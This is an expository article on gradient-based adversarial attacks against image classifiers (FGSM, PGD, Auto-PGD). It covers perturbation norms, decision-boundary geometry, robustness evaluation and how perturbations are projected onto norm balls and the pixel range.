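# Gradient-based and boundary-following adversarial attacks on image classifiers, and the clipping of their perturbations

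## Images, decision boundaries and the size of a perturbation

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a search for a small change to an image that alters the class the classifier assigns to it. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers run such attacks mostly on their own models, to test how well the models withstand inputs designed to mislead them.

The problem predates deep learning. According to *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020), doubts about the security of learning systems go back to 2004, and early studies showed that a few well-chosen edits to an email could get it past a linear spam filter. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates from a 2013 conference, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) also attacked non-linear classifiers by following the gradient,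 which measures how fast the classifier's score changes as each input value changes. Their main target was a detector of malicious PDF files, but they also altered a handwritten "3", ten grey levels at a time, until a linear classifier labelled it a "7".

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in deep networks and named the altered images "adversarial examples". For every network and every image they tried, they produced a close copy that the network misclassified. On AlexNet, an early deep network for photographs, the average change over 64 examples was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file.

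Computing a gradient normally requires white-box access, which *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) takes to include knowledge of the model's trained parameters. This assumption is generous to an attacker but natural for developers testing their own model. Denying the attacker this access protects a model less than one might hope. Biggio and colleagues withheld a trained PDF detector from the attacker, who instead trained a substitute on 100 samples and attacked that. The real detector failed only slightly less often than when the attacker had full access to it.

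### Images as points, classifiers as functions

A digital image is a grid of numbers. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard test collection, has 28 × 28 = 784 values, a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, and an ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528. Dividing each value by 255 brings it between 0 and 1, so an image with n values is a vector x in [0,1]^n, an n-dimensional box called the pixel range. A point outside this box does not correspond to any image.

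A classifier is a function f that takes such a point and returns one raw score, or logit, for each class. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. If y is the true class of x, the margin is

m(x) = f_y(x) − (highest logit of any other class).

If a classifier gives a picture of a cat logits of 5.0 for "cat", 4.2 for "dog" and 1.0 for "ship", the margin is 5.0 − 4.2 = 0.8. A negative margin means that the classifier misclassifies the image. The decision boundary is the set of images whose margin is zero. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) defines the boundary more broadly, as all points where two classes tie for the highest logit, but only ties that involve the true class matter when attacking one image.

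The attacker adds a vector δ, the perturbation, to the clean image x and submits x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a class t that the attacker chose in advance. The smallest untargeted perturbation is the smallest among all the targeted ones, so an attacker with enough time can target several classes in turn and keep the smallest perturbation found.

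### Four ways to measure size

Researchers use four norms to define how small a perturbation is. Each norm is a rule that turns a perturbation into a single number, though L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves its L0 size unchanged. The last column gives the size of the perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) under each rule.

| Norm | What it counts | What a tight limit permits | Size of the example |
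|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed values | a few values changed by any amount | 2 |
| L1 | sum of the absolute changes | a fixed total of change, often concentrated on few values | 0.7 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | moderate changes over many values, or a larger one on a few | 0.5 |
| L∞ | largest single change | every value changed, none by much | 0.4 |

The budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation size the attacker is allowed, and the norm ball is the set of all perturbations within that budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, use the usual CIFAR-10 budgets of 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞. For ImageNet, the budgets are 40, 3.0 and 4/255 respectively.

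These budgets allow very different sets of images. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 stays within the L∞ budget, but the perturbation's L2 length is about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times what the L∞ budget allows. Robustness in one norm therefore need not carry over to another. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, to test a CIFAR-10 classifier trained against L∞ perturbations. It classified 66.5% of test images correctly under attack in L∞ and 64.2% in L2, but only 9.1% in L1.

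### Two problems an attacker can pose

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, divide gradient-based attacks into two families according to what they hold fixed. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and x + δ in [0,1]^n.

Here ‖δ‖_p is the size of δ in the chosen norm, and L is a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the true class. The negative of the margin can be used as L.

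A minimum-norm attack takes misclassification as given and looks for the cheapest way to get it:

minimise ‖δ‖_p subject to m(x + δ) < 0 and x + δ in [0,1]^n.

A minimum-norm attack ends just beyond the decision boundary, while a fixed-budget attack uses its full budget and tends to end well inside the region of a wrong class. Biggio and colleagues preferred the fixed-budget version because a defender can defeat an input that only just crosses the boundary by shifting the decision threshold slightly. For measuring a model, the minimum-norm version gives more information per image, because the distance it finds determines the outcome at every budget.

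### The distance to a flat boundary

If we ignore the pixel range, the minimum-norm problem has an exact answer when there are two classes and the margin is a linear function, m(x) = w·x + b. Here w holds one weight per pixel value, and w·x is the sum of each value times its weight. The boundary is then a hyperplane, which in two dimensions is a straight line.

To reach it, the perturbation has to use up the whole margin, so w·δ must equal −(w·x + b). What remains is to find how much a perturbation of size D can change w·δ. In L∞ each entry of δ may be as large as D, and the best choice is to set every entry to D or −D according to the sign of its weight, which yields D times the sum of the absolute weights. In L1 the best choice is to spend all of D on the single largest weight. In L2 it is to move straight along w. The general rule, which *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear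 Classification on Separated Data* (2020) uses in the same way, is that the largest achievable change is D·‖w‖_q. The norm with index q is the dual of the norm with index p, and the two satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1. L2 is its own dual; L1 and L∞ are each other's. The boundary comes within reach as soon as D·‖w‖_q equals the margin, and hence

distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖_q.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) prove this for every p from 1 to ∞ in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. Their proof can be pictured as inflating a norm ball around x until it touches the hyperplane. In L∞ the ball is a cube, and the first contact always includes a corner.

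If w = (3, 4) and b = −2.5, a two-pixel image x = (0.5, 0.5) has a margin of 1.5 + 2 − 2.5 = 1.

| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Distance | Perturbation | Point on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 1/5 = 0.2 | (−0.12, −0.16) | (0.38, 0.34) |
| L∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 | (−0.143, −0.143) | (0.357, 0.357) |
| L1 | 4 | 1/4 = 0.25 | (0, −0.25) | (0.5, 0.25) |

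The two classes tie exactly at each of these points, so a successful attack must go slightly further. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the full condition: δ must reduce the margin, and |w·δ|/‖w‖_q must exceed the distance.

With more than two classes, each competitor has its own flat boundary with the true class, and the attacker needs to cross only the nearest, as *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) notes. The nearest boundary may not be the one with the runner-up. If the runner-up trails by 1 logit and the difference between its weight vector and the true class's has dual norm 5, its boundary is 1/5 = 0.2 away. If another class trails by 2 logits but the corresponding dual norm is 20, its boundary is only 2/20 = 0.1 away.

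The formula does not include the pixel range, so its solution may not be a valid image. If x = (0.4, 0.2) and b = −1, the margin is again 1, but the L1 solution would lower the second pixel by 0.25, to −0.05, which is outside the range. Lowering that pixel to zero removes only 0.8 of the margin, so the attacker must also lower the first pixel by 0.067 to remove the remaining 0.2. The true minimum is therefore 0.267 instead of 0.25. Biggio and colleagues saw the same pattern in their PDF experiments, where the attack on a linear classifier raised the feature with the largest weight to its upper limit, then did the same with each next largest in turn.

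The formula still shows how tiny changes to hundreds of pixels can change a classification when they all push the score in the same direction. If a linear classifier has 784 weights of size 0.1 and a margin of 1, the absolute weights sum to 78.4, so the L∞ distance is about 0.013, or just over three grey levels per pixel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that linear classifiers share this weakness, which commentators had often seen as a flaw of deep networks in particular.

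The same geometry explains why random noise is a poor attack. In n dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/√n of its length along w, so noise has to be roughly √n times as long as the best perturbation to cross the boundary. Franceschi and colleagues derive this ratio for L2, up to constant factors. For an ImageNet photograph, √n is about 388. Szegedy and colleagues also found random noise far less effective in their experiments on digits. Perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%, but the network still classified 51% of images correctly under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable to a person.

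### Why deep networks have no such formula

In a deep network, the effective weights depend on the input. Many networks are piecewise linear. Within a small region around x, the logits are linear functions and the formula holds with that region's weights, but the next region has different weights, and the nearest point of the boundary may be many regions away. Suppose the margin is 1 and falls at a rate of 2 per unit of distance. The formula predicts a crossing at a distance of 0.5. If the rate drops to 1 after a distance of 0.2, when the margin is 0.6, the crossing is instead at 0.8. A network of useful size has far too many regions to find the nearest crossing by checking them all.

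Szegedy and colleagues called finding the exact minimum perturbation "a hard problem" and approximated it instead. Their method would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, so that any local minimum is also the global minimum), but the loss of a neural network generally isn't. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) also describes the problem as hard, and Scionis and colleagues still write in 2026 that it has no closed-form solution. Attacks therefore proceed in steps, recomputing the gradient at each one.

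A flat boundary is still a useful approximation over short distances. Franceschi and colleagues took two-dimensional slices of the decision boundary of an ImageNet network and found very little curvature. Their predictions for random noise, which assume a nearly flat boundary, also matched measurements on 200 ImageNet images with VGG-19, another deep network. However, they took the slices along random directions, which attacks do not follow.

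### Robust accuracy and the robustness curve

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under attack at a given perturbation budget ε. If d(x) is the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error on image x, with d(x) = 0 for images the classifier already gets wrong, then robust accuracy is the share of images with d(x) > ε. Plotting it against ε gives the robustness curve, which starts at the accuracy on clean images and falls as the budget grows.

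Five images with distances 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 give a curve that starts at 80%, is at 60% for a budget of 0.25 and 40% for 0.5, and reaches zero at 0.9. The median perturbation size is 0.3. Studies of minimum-norm attacks often report only the median, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues describe as the budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

Comparing two models at a single budget can mislead, because their robust accuracy curves may cross. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers by robust accuracy at a series of L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places as the budget varied. All ten ImageNet classifiers ranked under L∞ moved by at least two places. A claim that one model is more robust than another therefore needs to specify a norm and a range of budgets.

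### Why a failed attack proves nothing

The definition of robust accuracy relies on the true minimum distance, which nobody can compute for a deep network of realistic size. The size of a successful perturbation found by an attack is only an upper bound on that distance. If the attack finds no such perturbation within the budget, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true one, and a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that people may deploy models with a false sense of security for this reason.

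The early PDF experiments contain an example of what later work calls gradient masking. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool than the other classifiers. Biggio and colleagues traced this to regions where the network's output was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When they added a term that drew the search towards typical harmless files, it no longer stalled and many more of the attacks succeeded.

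The gap persists with modern tools. On one ImageNet classifier, AutoAttack estimated robust accuracy at 20.3% for an L2 budget of 3.0. Scionis and colleagues lowered the estimate to 15.5% for the same model and budget by combining minimum-norm attacks. The 4.8-point difference was therefore error in the AutoAttack estimate, and 15.5% is still only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

Since further computation can only lower a measured curve, Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new model with little computation and rejecting it if its curve already lies below that of a thoroughly tested established model. This saves computation, but it doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, because the established model's curve is also an upper bound and a better attack might lower it further.

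Certified bounds are lower bounds on the true distance, with a proof that no perturbation under a certain size can change the predicted class. Szegedy and colleagues sketched an early version, which multiplies the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch a change in its input. A small product rules out adversarial examples, but they may or may not exist when the product is large.

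## Gradient attacks within a fixed perturbation budget

For a linear classifier, the best perturbation of a given size has an exact formula. Gradient attacks on deep networks reuse this formula by treating the network as linear around the current image. The fast gradient sign method does this once, at the clean image. Iterative attacks take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

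Let g be the gradient of the loss at the clean image x, with one entry for each pixel value. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g·δ.

The attacker cannot change the first term, so the task is to make g·δ as large as possible subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε. This is the problem already solved for the distance to a flat boundary, with g in place of the weights w. The largest achievable increase is therefore ε·‖g‖_q, and the best perturbations carry over:

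- **L∞:** δ = ε·sign(g).
- **L2:** δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, because g·δ equals ‖g‖₂·‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
- **L1:** the whole budget goes to the entry with the largest absolute gradient.

For g = (6, −3, 2) and ε = 0.1, the steps are as follows.

| Norm | Best perturbation | Predicted increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 × 11 = 1.1 |
| L2 | (0.086, −0.043, 0.029) | 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 |
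| L1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 |

Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so an L1 step can't change any coordinate by more than 1. To use the whole of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 12, an attacker must spread it over at least twelve coordinates, starting with those that have the largest gradients.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the L∞ version as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one forward and one backward pass. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the L2 version as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

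For logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation within the budget, because the loss always rises as the margin falls. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, such a classifier had an error rate of 1.6% at separating handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised it to 99%. At the same budget, a deeper network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A budget of 0.25 is about 64 of the 256 grey levels, but MNIST images are almost purely black and white, and people can still read the altered digits.

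For deep networks, the linear approximation becomes less accurate as the step grows. The 2018 survey cites ImageNet error rates of 63–69% under FGSM for budgets from 2 to 32 grey levels, so a sixteenfold increase in budget made little difference. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) offers a possible reason. It found that networks switch from one linear region to another significantly more often along the FGSM direction than along random directions. The flatness that Franceschi and colleagues found along random directions is therefore not a reliable indication of how a network behaves along an attack direction.

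### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard way to test a model. In L∞ it runs as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point in the norm ball around x, or start at x itself.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
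3. Move by a step size α in the best direction for the norm, which in L∞ is the sign of the gradient.
4. If the new point lies outside the permitted set, replace it with the nearest permitted point.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

With Π for the projection in step 4, the update is

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α·sign(∇L(x_t, y))).

The attack climbs the loss, so "descent" refers to the negative of the loss.

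A two-pixel example shows why recomputing the gradient matters. Suppose that changing the pixels by a and b gives a margin of

m = 1.1 − 10a − 2b + 100ab,

that the loss is −m, and that the L∞ budget is 0.1. At the clean image, the gradient of the loss is (10, 2), so FGSM raises both pixels by 0.1. The linear approximation predicts a margin of 1.1 − 1.2 = −0.1, which would be a misclassification. The actual margin is 0.9 because the term 100ab adds 1. PGD with a step size of 0.04, started at the clean image to keep the numbers simple, takes a different route.

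| Step | Perturbation (a, b) | Margin | Gradient of the loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.10 | (10, 2) |
| 1 | (0.04, 0.04) | 0.78 | (6, −2) |
| 2 | (0.08, 0) | 0.30 | (10, −6) |
| 3 | (0.10, −0.04) | −0.22 | (14, −8) |
| 4 | (0.10, −0.08) | −0.54 | (18, −8) |
| 5 | (0.10, −0.10) | −0.70 | (20, −8) |

After the first step, the gradient for the second pixel changes sign, so the attack starts changing that pixel in the opposite direction. At step 3, the raw update would set a to 0.12, but the projection reduces it to 0.10. The image is now misclassified, but the attack continues to the corner of the norm ball and stays there.

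In *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021), Cheng, Song and colleagues object to taking the sign of the gradient at every step because it turns the path away from the gradient. For a gradient of (0.5, 0.1), the sign step points along (1, 1), which is 33.7° off. They move along the gradient itself, with the same Euclidean length as the sign step. In this example, the linear approximation predicts a loss increase of 0.72α instead of 0.6α, but the first pixel moves by 1.39α, so the advantage holds only while the perturbation budget leaves room for that larger change. If each step must stay within α in L∞, the sign step remains the best choice. Cheng and colleagues also measured their gains mainly on models other than the one that supplied the gradients, so their results provide little evidence about white-box attacks.

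### Step size, number of steps and restarts

If the step size is too small, PGD may stop before it reaches the useful part of the norm ball. Ten steps of ε/100 cover at most a tenth of the distance from the centre to the surface. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) proposes a check for such incomplete runs. The check records the best loss so far at each step, then divides the improvement over the last k steps by the improvement over the whole run. If the loss improved by 2.0 in total and by 0.5 during the last ten steps, the ratio is 0.25, and the attack needs more steps or larger ones.

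Steps that are too large can skip over the perturbations that cause an error. Suppose that only changes between 0.045 and 0.055 to a certain pixel cause an error, and that the loss peaks at 0.05. With a step size of 0.04, an attack that starts from zero moves to 0.04, then to 0.08, then back to 0.04, and so on indefinitely. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) saves computation by stopping an attack when it enters such a cycle. Without further randomness, an attack that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same path, so stopping it loses no successes. On several ImageNet models, this method often needed about a tenth of the iterations of standard PGD.

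The benefit of adding steps soon diminishes. In the same paper, PGD needed a median of only three iterations to cause an error on an undefended ImageNet network, with a budget of 4/255 and a step size of ε/4. The loss also levelled off quickly in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, saw the same levelling off with fixed step sizes and concluded that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

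Restarts repeat the attack from new random points, and an image counts as misclassified if any run succeeds. For a CIFAR-10 model trained on attacked images, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that an attack with 100 steps and no restarts lowered robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%, but 100 steps with 1,000 restarts lowered it to 52.9%. The last figure comes from 1,000 test images and has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reran PGD with three random starts per image on several image models. Success rates rose on all four datasets, but the comparison between the two types of model came out the same.

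Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on individual images from 100,000 random starting points each. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had very similar losses. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find points with much higher loss, so a model robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. However, small differences in loss still matter for images close to the decision boundary. Their CIFAR-10 network had a reported robust accuracy of 47.04%, which Croce and Hein lowered to 44.28% with a single gradient attack that used a different loss and an adaptive step size.

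Restarts also use up queries. AttackBench (Cinà and colleagues) allowed each attack 2,000 queries per image and scored its optimality from 0 to 1 by how close its robustness curve came to the best curve from all tested attacks combined. On CIFAR-10 in L1, one attack scored 0.91 with a single start, while another library's version, which uses five starts by default, scored 0.26 because it ran out of queries before trying smaller budgets. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) suggested drawing the step size at random, which adds variety and takes less computation than restarts. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, this attack outperformed classical PGD with no extra computation.

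### Auto-PGD: a step size that adapts to progress

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD so that the user chooses only the number of iterations. The attack starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the norm ball, and reduces it when progress slows.

Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD update z from the current point x_k. It then combines this with momentum, which carries over part of the previous move:

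x_{k+1} = Π(x_k + 0.75·(z − x_k) + 0.25·(x_k − x_{k−1})).

This dampens sudden changes of direction while the steps are large.

At certain checkpoints, the attack halves its step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles that the first can miss. If the loss repeatedly rises for three steps and falls back to its starting value on the fourth, 75% of the steps increase the loss, but there is no net gain.

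Each time the attack halves its step size, it restarts from the best point it has found so far, because smaller steps keep the search closer to where it starts.

The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, with a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the attack halves its step size at every checkpoint, it runs 22 iterations at 2ε and 19 at ε, and the step size reaches ε/64 by iteration 93. A larger iteration budget lengthens the intervals. The loss then rises more slowly at first but ends higher, whereas with a fixed step size, PGD tends to level off regardless of the budget.

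Cinà and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger set of attacks, where none of those that came first in their rankings used a fixed step size. Nearly all the highly ranked attacks also normalised the gradient or kept only its sign, so that its length did not affect the size of the step. These attacks differ in other ways too, so we can't tell from the rankings alone how much each feature contributes.

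### The choice of loss

Changing the loss can matter more than changing the step size. If z_i is the logit of class i, y is the true class and z_(1), z_(2), z_(3) are the three highest logits in descending order, the common choices are:

- **Cross-entropy:** CE = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j). This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class.
- **Logit difference:** LD = max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y. This is the negative of the margin. Croce and Hein call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner.
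- **Difference of logits ratio:** DLR = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)). This divides the logit difference by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits.

Adding a constant to all logits, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change the predicted class. Ideally, these changes would not affect the loss either. The cat picture with logits of 5.0, 4.2 and 1.0 shows how they affect the three losses.

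| Loss | Original logits | Logits plus 3 | Logits times 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.0003 |
| Logit difference | −0.8 | −0.8 | −8 |
| DLR | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

All three losses are invariant to adding a constant to every logit, but only DLR is also invariant to scaling the logits. Scaling multiplies the gradient of the logit difference by a constant, which doesn't affect the sign step unless the numbers become too large or too small for the computer to represent. Cross-entropy is more sensitive to scaling because its gradient shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes more confident, and rounding can make it exactly zero.

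DLR needs at least three classes. Croce and Hein also define a version for a target class t,

−(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2),

which needs four. In AutoAttack, they run it against the nine wrong classes with the highest logits at the clean image. They keep cross-entropy as a second loss partly because it pushes down the probability of the true class. This helps against classifiers with random components, which may return to the right answer if an attacked image is only just misclassified.

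To separate the effects of loss and step size, Croce and Hein attacked 43 models trained for L∞ robustness. They compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, which used step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. The table shows average robust accuracy for Auto-PGD and for PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, which was the PGD version that most often did best. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

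| Loss | Fixed-step PGD | Auto-PGD | Models where Auto-PGD beat all six versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Logit difference | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

Replacing cross-entropy with the logit difference lowered the average by more than four points, while the adaptive step size lowered it by one or two. DLR's advantage over the logit difference is mainly in the worst cases, since on individual models the logit difference was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. Auto-PGD did worse mostly on models where a fixed step size of 2ε worked best. In L∞, a step of that size moves every pixel value to one end of its allowed interval, so the attack jumps between corners of the norm ball. Croce and Hein compare this to an informed random search, which can work better than gradient ascent in smaller steps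 when a defence distorts the gradients.

The loss may also explain a large gap between two Auto-PGD implementations in AttackBench. On ImageNet, the original code had optimality scores of 0.36 in L2 and 0.39 in L∞, while another library's version scored 0.96 and 0.97. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used cross-entropy and the library used DLR by default, but they did not test the effect of this difference separately.

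### Does the path reveal how robust a model is?

Testers usually keep only the final result of a PGD run. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the whole path to see whether it was informative about a model's robustness. The study used a small network with two convolutional layers and Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 greyscale images of clothing. It compared a normally trained model with two models trained partly on attacked images, at L∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2.

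The attack took 20 steps of ε/4 from a random start. To measure robust accuracy, Durgule used three restarts on 10,000 test images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Against ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Against ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For the path analysis, the study recorded single runs on 3,000 correctly classified images per model and reported three measures at a budget of 0.1. The first was average loss, which rose almost identically for the two robust models, with final values only 0.052 apart. The second was the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. This differed much more between the robust models, averaging 0.758 at the first step for the model trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the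 model trained at 0.2. The third was the step at which the classifier first made an error. The normally trained model misclassified most images immediately, while the model trained at 0.2 classified many correctly through all 20 steps.

Durgule concludes that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness, because the two robust models had similar curves but differed by 60 percentage points in robust accuracy. But that gap is at a budget of 0.2. The curves are from a budget of 0.1, where the models differ by only 2.3 points, so similar curves would be expected. The gradient result is better evidence that attacks can proceed differently on two models and still succeed about equally often, since the models had very different gradient behaviour and nearly equal robust accuracy at the same budget. Counting steps to failure adds little independent evidence, because the share of images that survive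 the last step is close to a measure of robust accuracy. The study also used only one small network and one dataset, so it can't show how common these patterns are.

### From a fixed budget to a minimum distance

PGD and Auto-PGD usually end on the surface of the norm ball, because the loss tends to keep rising as the perturbation grows. When they do, the size of the final perturbation reflects the budget rather than the distance to the decision boundary. In the two-pixel example, PGD ends at an L∞ size of 0.1, although the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary has a size of about 0.072. Stopping at the first error would not give a smaller perturbation in this example, because the size has already reached 0.1 by then.

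A tester has to run the attack at several budgets to estimate the minimum distance. In the example, the attack succeeds at 0.1, fails at 0.05, succeeds at 0.075, and fails at 0.0625 and 0.06875. These five runs narrow the estimate to between 0.06875 and 0.075.

Cinà and colleagues automated this search for each image. They start at a budget of 100 in L0, 10 in L1, 1 in L2 or 1/255 in L∞, then double it after each failure or halve it after each success until one budget has failed and another has succeeded. After that, they repeatedly test the midpoint. If the L∞ distance is 5/255, the first four runs use budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels, and the remaining six narrow the interval to a sixteenth of a grey level.

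Searching over several budgets with a fixed number of queries leaves fewer iterations for the attack at each budget. At two queries per iteration, 2,000 queries allow 1,000 iterations in a single run, but only about 100 in each of ten runs. If the attack fails at a budget where an adversarial image exists, the search moves to larger budgets and the final estimate will be too large.

Auto-PGD performed well under these limits in AttackBench. On ImageNet in L1, it scored 0.98, slightly above the 0.97 of PDPGD, which is designed to find minimum-norm perturbations. Auto-PGD took about three times as long, which Cinà and colleagues attribute to both the budget search and the original implementation.

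## Projecting a perturbation onto a norm ball and the pixel range

A gradient step can break two limits at once. It can push the perturbation past its budget, and it can push pixel values below 0 or above 1. An iterative attack therefore has to bring each proposed perturbation v back into the permitted set, which is the intersection of the norm ball and the pixel range. For a clean image x, this set contains every perturbation δ with

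‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and −x_i ≤ δ_i ≤ 1 − x_i for each pixel value i.

The second condition limits the perturbation so that every pixel stays within the valid range. If that range is 0 to 1, a pixel value of 0.8 can rise by at most 0.2 or fall by at most 0.8.

Projection means choosing the permitted δ closest to v in Euclidean distance, whichever norm defines the budget. For L1, L2 and L∞, the norm ball and the pixel range are both convex, meaning a straight line between two points in either set stays in that set. Their intersection is therefore convex, and a closed convex set has exactly one point nearest to v (Liu and Ye, 2009, *Efficient Euclidean Projections in Linear Time*).

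A common shortcut is to project v onto the norm ball and then clip the resulting image to the pixel range. This always gives a permitted perturbation, because the clean image lies inside the pixel range and clipping can only move a value back towards its clean value. But it may not give the one nearest to v. L1 and L2 limit the combined size of the changes to all pixels, and the projection ignores the pixel range. It may therefore shrink some changes to make room for others that clipping then removes, and clipping does not restore the changes that were shrunk. In L∞, each pixel value has its own limit, so this problem does not arise.

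### One clip in L∞

The L∞ budget limits each entry of δ to the interval from −ε to ε, and the pixel range limits it to the interval from −x_i to 1 − x_i. Both limits hold exactly when δ_i lies where the two intervals overlap. The squared distance to v is a sum with one term per entry, so the attack can minimise each term separately, and the nearest point of an interval is the clipped value. The whole projection is therefore

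δ_i = clip(v_i, max(−ε, −x_i), min(ε, 1 − x_i)).

Suppose a step would raise a pixel from level 250 to 262, and the budget is 8 grey levels. The budget allows a rise of 8 and the pixel range a rise of 5, so the projection returns 5. Clipping to the budget first reduces the rise from 12 to 8 and then to 5, while clipping to the pixel range first reduces it directly to 5. The order never matters, because both intervals of allowed changes contain zero and therefore overlap.

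Clipping at every step can stop an attack from making progress. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for a single perturbation that would work on many images, with a limit of 10 grey levels. Their perturbation quickly reached the limit, and clipping then made further updates ineffective. They shrank its values to between −5 and 5, which kept its pattern and left room for new updates. But a perturbation at the limit can also be the best one available, as in the two-pixel example of PGD, where the attack stopped at the best corner of the norm ball.

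### Soft thresholding in L1

Projecting onto an L1 ball takes more work, because the budget applies to the sum of all the changes. If v is over budget, the solution is

δ_i = sign(v_i)·max(|v_i| − λ, 0).

This operation, called soft thresholding, subtracts the same amount λ from every magnitude and sets a magnitude to zero if it would become negative. When an entry has already been reduced by r, reducing it slightly further adds to the squared distance at a rate of 2r. If two non-zero entries had been reduced by different amounts, shifting a little of the reduction from the more reduced entry to the less reduced one would therefore bring δ closer to v. So at the nearest point, all non-zero entries have been reduced by the same amount.

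For example, the magnitudes in v = (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) add up to 1.5, which exceeds a budget of 0.6. Soft thresholding with λ = 0.4 gives (0.5, 0.1, 0), which adds up to 0.6. Multiplying v by 0.4 would also meet the budget, but the result, (0.36, 0.2, 0.04), is at a distance of 0.62 from v instead of 0.57. Unlike scaling, soft thresholding removes small changes, so perturbations tend to stay concentrated on few pixels.

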